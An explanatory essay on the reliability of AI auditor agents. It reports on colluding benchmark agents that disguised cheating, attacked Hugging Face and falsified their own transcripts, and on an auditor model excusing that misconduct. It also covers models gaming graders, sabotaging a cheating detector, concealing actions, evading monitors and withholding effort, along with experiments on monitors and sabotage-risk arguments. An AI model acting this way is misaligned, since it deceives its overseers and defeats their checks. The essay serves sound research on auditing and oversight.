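In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, some of which were unintentionally impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages and worked together to disguise cheating as honest solutions. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

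Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact confidential information. METR used about $400,000 in free credits for running OpenAI's models.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) estimates that the transcripts alone are as long as roughly 10,000 typical novels. Reading them at a rate of one novel a day would take about 27 years.

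GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, although it was one of the models under investigation. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on Sol. Nearly all the others ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release and that the investigators could not query. Sol's cybersecurity filters interfered with the analysis at first, so OpenAI had to give the investigators a version without them.

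The investigators ran twelve searches of the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to warn them. In each search, Sol went through every transcript in sections, listed relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the rest, looked further into some transcripts and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read these reports and looked up some of the passages themselves.

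By the time a person read about an event, agents had already decided whether to list it, how to rate it and whether to include it in the report. For three of the twelve searches, the investigators did not have time to read much of even the reports.

### Missed data and invented differences

Some of the agents' mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expect that other errors remain in their findings.

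Several searches missed things that later work uncovered. The first search for deception did not show that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. The investigators learned this on their third visit and added a search for tampering, which found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts. That search also missed some cases, including tampering by the agent that had started the message board.

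The agents also made mistakes when checking how much data was missing. On the second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts and wanted to know what share of the activity these covered. They picked messages at random and had an agent look for the transcript each one came from. The agent found the transcripts for 3 out of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI later searched in more detail and found 6. In a larger test, OpenAI estimated the coverage at roughly 30%, and it then supplied the much bigger set of transcripts used for most of the final report.

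That check may have mattered more than any of the searches, because reading the first 285 transcripts more carefully could not have made up for the missing ones. According to Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, the investigators learned about the falsified entries and the structure of the agents' projects only after they had the larger set.

Results also depended on how the investigators defined a behaviour. In one search, at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were about 50%, but they used looser criteria and counted some other kinds of tampering.

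Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. But they say the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI, and that changing the prompts improved the results somewhat. Greenblatt thinks they got a fairly good overall picture of the agents' reasoning on important topics, such as whether the agents knew that people would object to their actions.

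### Approval from the message board

The investigators also found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with a description that made it sound harmless. The Sol agent that wrote up the incident did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

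The investigators asked another Sol agent to review the case. It replied that the original account might have made the behaviour sound more worrying than it was, because the attacker had received approval "from the board" and might have believed that the code's owner approved too. The board was the message board where the agents were planning the attack. The first agent's account had already been lenient, and the second agent added an excuse instead of correcting it. Albergotti compared this to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers had approved the job.

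Sol may have picked up this idea of authority from the transcripts. The agents on the message board assigned work to one another, asked for permission and usually obeyed vetoes. One agent wanted to email a researcher for access to a dataset, asked the board for consent and dropped the plan when another agent objected. After reading many such exchanges, a model might start to treat the board's approval as a real justification. The investigators did not test this explanation.

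Such sympathy can distort an audit in more than one way. Wijk and colleagues worry that Sol made the agents' reasoning and deceptions look too innocent and also exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. An auditor that repeats an agent's description of itself as a project's owner makes the agent sound important and the project sound real. Until their third visit, the investigators were unsure how much of the coordination was genuine.

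AI auditors' most reassuring conclusions deserve the most caution. Sol reported that the agents reasoned only rarely and weakly about hiding their actions from people, but a sympathetic auditor would report the same thing. OpenAI's researchers shared this impression, though their work was unfinished. Sympathy is a less likely explanation for the finding that no agent in the transcripts tried to alert a human, because a sympathetic auditor would probably have reported any attempt.

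The investigators had no protection against an auditor that lied on purpose. They noticed no specific lie but weren't confident they would have detected one. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ajeya Cotra called their method "completely not robust" to the possibility that Sol was holding back the most worrying material, though she did not think it had.

### Why spot checks were hard

The investigators tried checking a sample of an agent's work as a safeguard, but the work was hard to check. The agents under investigation wrote to one another in dense shorthand, partly because messages had a length limit. A request to "hold", for example, made little sense to someone who did not know what the sender and recipient had been doing for the previous few hours. To confirm one anecdote, a person might have to read long stretches of several transcripts.

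Sol's agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and often did not highlight the most important findings. The investigators had to "defer to these agents to a substantial extent".

The investigators also worked with the data only at OpenAI's offices, and added some anecdotes to their report after leaving. In one, other agents pressed an agent to give up its chance of success for the group's benefit. The investigators could not tell from Sol's account whether Sol had confirmed that the agent did so, and they could no longer check the data.

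It was easier to check when an agent had acted than whether it had meant to deceive someone, because only the timing could be compared with known answers. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators and their agents devised a way to estimate it. They tested the method by leaving out one known time at a time and estimating it from the others. Across about 139,000 such tests, the median error was about 12 seconds. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were correct to within a few minutes.

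### What a person can sign

Ghanem and Al-Bander want a named person to sign every audit opinion, but that person may not be able to tell whether the opinion is right. Suppose an agent's report on the pathogen filter contains 200 factual claims, 10 of them wrong. If the signer checks 20 randomly chosen claims against the original records, there is about a one-in-three chance that all 20 will be correct. Even checking all 200 would not reveal what the agent had left out.

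*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, recommends that the human reviewer read the records an auditor agent cites instead of the agent's summary. *Transect* (2026) describes software that turns long transcripts into reports linked to their sources, and warns that AI scanners can overstate their confidence and that people can read too much into the results. Links would probably have saved METR's investigators time, but they would not have explained the shorthand and would have led only to passages that Sol had chosen.

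To find omissions, the signer also has to read some records the agent did not select. The investigators did read some random passages, though most of what they read came from their agents' selections. Before opening the agent's report on the pathogen filter, the signer could read a few dozen random pages that the filter let through. This would not find rare failures, but it might suggest questions that nobody had put to the agent. Sloan, in *digital pantograph*, points out that a model answers the questions it receives, whereas people who read the documents themselves also think of new ones. The investigators began searching for tampering in much this way, to follow up on something they had found while looking into deception.

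The signer also needs to know how well the auditor agent works. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), practitioners who used agents to help test AI systems wanted to know how reliable the agents were and whether their attacks were up to date. The paper recommends recording the version of every auditing agent and prompt, and evaluating them periodically along with the system under test. A developer could insert a few transcripts with known misconduct into each audit and count how many the agent describes correctly. To detect sympathy, the developer should also check whether the agent calls the misconduct malicious, because an agent can find the right passage and then excuse it.

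With this information, a person could sign a statement that the quoted events took place and that the agent caught, say, 17 of 20 planted cases. A statement that no serious misconduct occurred would need much stronger evidence. A signer who cannot obtain that evidence should say so in the opinion, as Wijk and colleagues did in their report.

### Auditors that change their verdict

Sol took on the perspective of agents that were not trying to persuade it. In an audit, the builder agent may also get to answer the auditor's objections. Rohit Krishnan tested what happens when it does in an experiment he described in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Strange Loop Canon, May 2026).

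Krishnan created 150 cases about purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its weaknesses. In each case, an agent called the actor had some evidence for its decision, but not quite enough to satisfy the policy. For example, a model might pass its overall test but perform poorly for small businesses. The policy required the developer to disclose such a weakness or have an approved plan to deal with it.

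The actor submitted its decision and evidence, and an auditor agent gave a private initial verdict. In most cases the actor could then reply before the auditor gave its final verdict. Krishnan counted a failure when the auditor first found the case suspicious or non-compliant but then changed its verdict to "compliant" or "compliant with caveats", even though the actor had supplied no new admissible evidence.

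This happened in 12% of cases. In the model-card example, the actor admitted that its evidence was incomplete but argued that disclosure and follow-up testing would be enough, and the auditor agreed. Krishnan calls this process "caveat laundering" because the actor presents missing evidence as a caveat, which the auditor then treats as permission.

He also tried reminding the auditor to stay independent, to accept legitimate clarification, and not to let confidence, urgency or a polished explanation replace evidence. The failure rate fell to 4%. All the remaining failures concerned model cards, and they were most common when the auditor had the raw evidence and the actor could see the auditor's full reasoning. An actor that can see the auditor's exact objection can tailor its reply to it.

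When the actor could not reply, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases. If the true rate had been 12%, a result of 0 out of 25 would occur about 4% of the time, so the reply probably did matter, though the comparison is small. Krishnan does not report how many cases the 12% and 4% failure rates are based on. A drop from 12% to 4% would rarely happen by chance with 125 cases in each group (15 failures to 5), but it would mean very little with 25 in each (3 failures to 1).

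Krishnan published the experiment informally and did not name the models. He also designed every case to lack sufficient evidence, so the results cannot show whether the reminder made auditors too stubborn. An auditor that ignored every reply would have scored perfectly, even though it would also ignore a builder who had a good answer.

An earlier experiment, *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025), helps explain why the builder's reply matters. Models answered multiple-choice questions and then saw a conflicting answer from another model. They switched more often when the conflicting answer came as a user's follow-up than when they saw both answers together and had to choose. They also switched more often when the follow-up included detailed reasoning, even if that reasoning led to a wrong answer. A developer could therefore show the auditor's objection and the builder's reply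 side by side to a new auditor, instead of asking the original auditor to reconsider. The experiment used models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may have changed.

Newer models can resist some kinds of pressure well. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) reports on nine models that made accounting judgments while others tried to influence them. None gave way significantly when a client asked for a lower estimate, and eight of the nine escalated the matter when the client hinted at a job offer. The models differed much more in how often they gave in to a partner or a colleague at their own firm. Under auditing standards, a client's opinion is explicitly not evidence, but a partner's comments are a legitimate part of the audit.

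An auditor agent may regard a builder agent as more like a colleague than a client, since both work for the same developer. If so, the developer should state that the builder's explanations are not evidence. Krishnan suggests a stricter rule. An auditor that has objected to missing evidence may approve the case only if it receives that evidence or withdraws the requirement and explains why. He concedes that this may be too rigid, because people sometimes have good reason to change their minds when someone explains the same facts differently.

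### Sympathy or family resemblance

The investigation cannot show whether Sol excused the attackers because some of them were also Sol. Only Sol and related OpenAI models read the transcripts, so there is no unrelated auditor to compare them with. The research model behind most of the attack may also have been closely related to Sol. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, understood OpenAI's account to mean that it was a version of Sol with extra training in persistence. Krishnan did not compare related and unrelated pairs of models either.

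Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, came closer to separating sympathy from other causes. They trained a small model to break rules and had an untrained copy of it judge the answers. The copy flagged some violations when it saw only the answer, but approved the same answers after reading the trained model's reasoning. A model from another family was hardly ever fooled, but it was also more capable, so either difference could explain the result.

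A better test would have two models, A and B, each write transcripts and each audit both sets. People would first label the harmful and harmless acts, and the researchers would set both auditors to the same false-positive rate. Suppose the auditors then missed these shares of the harmful acts:

| Auditor | Transcripts by A | Transcripts by B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 26% |
| B | 18% | 18% |

On A's transcripts, A misses 12 percentage points more than B does, which looks like loyalty to its own family. But A also misses 8 points more on B's transcripts, so most of the gap comes from A being a worse auditor. The effect of auditing one's own family is

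(12 − 8) ÷ 2 = 2 percentage points.

To measure sympathy, the researchers would rerun the test on the same transcripts after people had rewritten each agent's reasoning as a neutral third-person description. The facts would stay the same, but the auditor would no longer read the agent's own justification for its actions. If the average miss rate fell from 23% to 15%, sympathy would account for 8 percentage points, four times the family effect.

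The labelling would take a lot of work. With 400 harmful acts by each model, the standard error of the family effect would be about 2 points, so the test could probably detect a 6-point effect but not the 2-point effect in this example. Researchers could avoid some of the work by starting from the labelled logs that Hall and Thompson used.

If the family effect turns out to be large, METR should use another developer's model in its next investigation, provided the host permits it. If sympathy is the larger problem, changing what the auditor reads would help more than changing the model, because an unrelated model would make many of the same excuses.

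An auditor should still see the agents' reasoning, because many of the agents acknowledged there that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. The auditor could judge the actions first, record its verdict, then read the reasoning and judge again. People could focus on the cases in which the second verdict was more lenient.

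## Whether an agent would falsify a check on purpose

Leniency, shared errors and sympathy can each lead an agent to approve a faulty pathogen filter without intending to deceive. An agent could also find that the filter fails but report that it works. It might do this because training had rewarded it for passing tests, because it was protecting itself or other models, or because it had a lasting hidden aim. Each motive would produce a different pattern of false reports.

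A reward-seeking agent does whatever it expects to earn a high score. It may inflate a filter's catch rate if it expects credit for a filter that works. If it expects credit for finding faults instead, it will look for them even in a filter it wrote, and may invent some. Because it has no attachment to the filter, a developer can change its reports by changing what the scorer rewards, provided the scorer can distinguish real faults from invented ones.

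An agent that protects other models would probably be honest when testing an ordinary program, such as a filter, because nobody retrains a model when such a program fails. Its reports would become unreliable when it tested a model, especially a copy of itself, that the developer might retrain or withdraw after a bad result.

An agent with a hidden aim would be the hardest to catch because it would report accurately almost all the time, including whenever it suspected a test, and falsify only the few checks that mattered to its aim. Even a thousand accurate audits would therefore be weak evidence that the next one was accurate.

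### How often agents cheat

All five leading models that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested cheated in its cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Nobody had prompted them to cheat. The institute counted an action as cheating if it broke an explicit rule or went outside the scope of the task. A language model labelled the cheating from the records and may have missed some, so the institute treats its rates as lower bounds. When the testers asked about it afterwards, the models called their cheating wrong less than half the time, so asking an agent whether it followed the rules is a poor substitute for reading its log.

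Logs usually record what happened. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone, and 5 in which it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent in the catalogued incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence. But the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of their transcripts, so developers can't rely on a record being intact unless they store it where agents can't change it.

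Even a low cheating rate adds up over a long audit. Suppose an agent has a 4% chance of cheating on each of 20 checks, independently of the others. The chance of at least one falsified check is then

1 − 0.96²⁰ = 56%.

With a 1% chance per check, it would be 18%. A real agent that cheats once may be more likely to cheat again, so the cheating could be concentrated in fewer audits.

### Doing what the grader rewards

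How often an agent cheats does not show what it was trying to achieve. A model that tries to please its grader, the automatic process that scores its output, acts like one that tries to do what the developer intended when the grader rewards the behaviour the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these two motives apart by giving copies of the same model opposite beliefs about the grader.

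The researchers trained one copy of the model on invented documents implying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They trained the other copy on documents implying the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to its supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. The researchers used documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might have disbelieved the prompt or recognised that it was being tested.

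They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before seeing any of the documents as after, so it probably already acted as if the grader wanted the task finished. The researchers found a similar trend in 14 coding tests with trivial preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. As training went on, the model sided more with the grader against users or developers, but its choices between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

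These versions of o3 had received no safety training, the model is more than a year old, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. Early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs of the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the snapshots speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their output to suit it.

The 9% is encouraging for a developer who needs an auditor. The late version mostly kept its word when it believed that the grader valued honesty, so an agent might audit its own filter honestly if it expected to lose credit for a false pass. But nobody can score every check correctly, and a reward-seeking agent has no reason to avoid a false pass that the scorer can't recognise. Such an agent could also do well on safety tests, because they are graded, and still behave differently where it believed that nobody was grading.

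### A model that weakened a test for cheating

Anthropic's *From shortcuts to sabotage* (2025) describes a model that learned to cheat in training and then interfered with research on cheating. The researchers took a model that had learned only to predict text and taught it about ways to cheat, through extra documents or prompts. They then trained it on real programming tasks that Anthropic used for its production models, and it learned to cheat, as they expected.

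The model also misbehaved in other ways that the researchers had not expected. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and sometimes pretended to share its developer's values. The researchers also had it use Claude Code to work on the study's own code, including a tool for detecting cheating. In 12% of attempts, it tried to make the tool less effective. This is close to a builder agent falsifying a check, since the model was helping to build a test that could expose its own behaviour.

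Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. A developer who tested an auditor agent only by talking to it would have missed the problem. Anthropic got better results by preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, or using "inoculation prompting", in which the training instructions present cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat under those instructions, but it largely stopped generalising to other kinds of misconduct, perhaps because it no longer associated cheating with breaking rules.

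The 12% figure comes from an experimental model from 2025 that researchers had deliberately taught about cheating, so it does not estimate how often a released model would sabotage a check. Anthropic has since adopted inoculation prompting for its highest-risk training tasks. In February 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 showed about as much behaviour related to reward hacking as earlier models, despite much more reinforcement learning. It also reported that the model was more often overeager when operating a computer's graphical interface.

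Later experiments suggest that the wider misconduct depends on the details of training. In the August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic described an early snapshot of Opus 4.8 that it had trained to pursue reward. According to Mowshowitz, the model cheated more often in new situations that involved a reward or a grader, though not consistently, and otherwise seemed well behaved. It cheated much less when the researchers presented a task as a test for cheating, but when they warned it that they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide what it had done or interfere with its monitor. Such a model would be least reliable on tasks like audits, which nearly always involve some idea of passing or failing.

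Højmark and colleagues also measured the effect of training a model to cheat. In gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

### Shielding itself or other models

Some models have tried to conceal what they did. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos in which a model obtained a task's answers without authorisation, then tried to make its result look less suspicious. In an April 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier versions of the model had, in rare cases, actively concealed their actions. It linked the model's misconduct to completing difficult tasks, and reward-seeking would explain that at least as well as self-protection.

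Claude Mythos 5 also changed its answers depending on who might read them. It had attacked real systems during a cybersecurity exercise, and Anthropic later questioned it about the harm. The model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its response. An auditor who interviewed it for publication could therefore receive a more favourable account than its developer would. The answers were also inconsistent in other ways, so this is only a hint that the model was protecting itself.

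Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 describes several small tests of whether the model would protect another model. Opus 4.6 monitored another copy of itself in situations where a misaligned model might want to overlook the copy's misconduct. Anthropic observed no concerning behaviour, but another Claude model, Opus 4.5, did most of the grading.

Claude has also quietly withheld effort from safety research. For a controlled experiment, Anthropic asked it to find new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned. Claude improved existing methods but did not invent new ones, and Mowshowitz reports that staff discovered this only three days later, when someone read its notebook. He suspects a failure of process and trust, and thinks Claude may have had reason to object to such a request. But even a reasonable objection makes the result misleading if the agent doesn't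 disclose it, because a developer could conclude from the notebook that no new methods existed.

In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies of leading models that sabotaged code or gave wrong labels in simulated work. The researchers chose transcripts in which the model did not mention being in a test, but they did not take this omission as proof that it would act the same way in real use. They also warned that differences between models might partly reflect which versions of a scenario they tried.

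Researchers could distinguish loyalty from reward-seeking by showing an auditor the same misconduct by a copy of itself, an unrelated model and an ordinary program, and varying whether a bad report would lead to retraining. A model that shields its copies should become more lenient toward them only when a bad report would lead to retraining. A reward-seeking model should respond to the scoring rule, regardless of which system committed the misconduct.

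### The argument that current models have no hidden aims

Developers are unlikely to catch every falsified check, so they also argue that their models have no lasting reason to falsify one. Anthropic made this argument for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and concluded that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was "very low but not negligible". The argument depends on three claims about the model's aims.

Anthropic first claimed that its training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous hidden aims. People had widely used earlier Claude models without seeing warning signs, and Opus 4.6 had similar training and abilities. Anthropic also believed its training tasks were too narrow to reward power-seeking. When its researchers tried to create misaligned models, they found it hard to give them consistent, well-hidden aims. In one study, they needed extra training to stop the model from readily confessing.

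Anthropic said it had looked for such aims using simulated situations, tools for reading the model's internal activity, records of early use and outside testers, and had found none. It did find misconduct, such as the model using credentials in ways the user had not intended, but thought that a simple drive to finish assigned tasks explained most of it.

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not have hidden an aim from this assessment. The model still made careless mistakes with dates and sometimes deleted files by accident, so it seemed unlikely to keep a secret through thousands of monitored conversations. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without alerting a monitor, Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning.

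This argument covers some kinds of sabotage better than others. Anthropic rated how much protection it had against eight routes to catastrophe. The route most relevant to audits was widespread, deliberately poor work on safety research, which could include reporting fake data or drawing false conclusions. Anthropic rated monitoring as weak protection against this route and the model's lack of motive as strong protection, so it relied most on the model having no hidden aims.

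METR (2025), an outside reviewer, examined an earlier report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and agreed that the risk was low. But it thought Opus 4 could in theory do a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, which the evaluations would not make obvious. An auditor that reasoned this way could pass a faulty check without writing down a plan.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic thought its detailed arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. Anthropic also retroactively changed its February rating to "low".

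By August, Anthropic's central claim was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. If models can hide misconduct, seeing no misconduct is much less reassuring.

The incidents provide a partial test. In four cases, Claude models gained access to real outside systems during exercises that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic later found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. This supports its view that the models had no hidden aims. But it also acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe, which weakens its claim that such audits would find hidden aims.

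Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was simulated. It later thought the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, and regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did until the evidence became unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown the same evidence piece by piece without the earlier conversation.

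Biased reasoning of this kind is hard to classify as honest error or deliberate falsification. An agent testing the pathogen filter might treat every missed page as a labelling mistake, because that lets it finish the job, and then report a pass it appears to believe. A developer could guard against this by showing the missed pages to a fresh copy of the agent that has not seen the builder's explanations.

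In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful act about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how they would act on real systems.

### Whether the argument is circular

Claude models produced much of the evidence that Claude has no hidden aims. Opus 4.6 helped repair the software for its own evaluations. Opus 4.5 and earlier models ran or scored many of the alignment tests. To support the claim that its training tasks were narrow, Anthropic had Opus 4.5 rate how much each task might encourage a model to seek power. Apart from a few tasks for which the rating failed to run, none scored above 18 out of 100. Opus 4.5 also monitored employees' use of coding agents and raised about 10,000 flags a week. Claude Sonnet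 4.5 filtered and summarised the flags, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

None of this makes the argument strictly circular, because Anthropic did not assume that Opus 4.6 was honest. It relied on the older Opus 4.5, which had already behaved well in public use. But the two models are closely related, and Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 partly on transcripts from earlier models. If Opus 4.6 had acquired a hidden aim, Opus 4.5 might well have had it too.

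A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose the developer starts with a 5% chance that a new model has a hidden aim. An honest evaluator gives a clean result to 95% of models without such an aim and to 20% of models with one. After a clean result, the chance of a hidden aim falls to

(0.05 × 0.20) ÷ (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 1.1%.

Now suppose that whenever the new model has a hidden aim, the evaluator has a 50% chance of sharing it and covering for the model, giving it a clean result 95% of the time. Models with hidden aims then receive clean results 57.5% of the time on average, and the chance that a model with a clean result has a hidden aim is 3.1%. If the evaluator always shared the aim, that chance would stay at 5%, and the audit would provide no evidence.

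The argument is also circular in a more direct way, because the evidence that Opus 4.6 could not hide an aim depends partly on the assumption that it probably had none. That evidence is the model's low score on SHADE-Arena, which counts only if the model was really trying. Anthropic concedes that deliberate underperformance is harder to rule out on this kind of test than on ordinary programming tasks, but thinks it unlikely because its training is unlikely to produce hidden aims.

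That assumption depends on how Anthropic trained the model, and the company has since corrected part of its account. In February, it wrote that it did not train models in ways that would directly encourage their reasoning to look a certain way. By August, it had discovered that graders had accidentally seen the model's private reasoning in some training episodes. Mowshowitz puts the share of episodes at 0.2% for Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. A model rewarded this way could learn to write reasoning that looks good to a grader, which would make it less useful to an auditor.

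### Evidence that does not depend on Claude's honesty

Anthropic's staff spent tens of hours reading transcripts from the most important tests. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random or by other methods that did not use a model's scores. They found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering. Suppose they picked 60 transcripts at random and none contained a falsified score. They could then be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the scores were false. This would rule out routine falsification, but an agent that falsified one important check in a thousand would probably escape notice.

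Planting misconduct to see whether it is caught is another independent test. Anthropic's monitor caught 91% of 187 invented attacks and all 37 of a simpler set supplied by UK AISI, but the company had not tested the Sonnet filter that decided which flags reached a person. In a separate exercise, a researcher working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and did not accuse either of two harmless ones, though the saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing. Only one of Anthropic's major exercises used extensive training to make the misconduct hard to find, and it involved Claude Haiku 3.5, a much weaker model than Opus 4.6.

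Outsiders can expose gaps that planted cases and internal reading miss. Anthropic's first search for the cybersecurity incidents used agents to cover about 141,000 transcripts, but the agents missed a set of transcripts with internet access. Anthropic found that set while collecting material for METR, and it contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the first stage, which turned up no other cases as severe. There is no evidence that the original agents hid anything. METR has since agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the periods when they occurred.

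The February report also lists changes that would undermine its argument. One is a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena. Another is models coming to do nearly all the important work in a critical area of safety research, with no human expert regularly reviewing it closely enough to notice serious problems.
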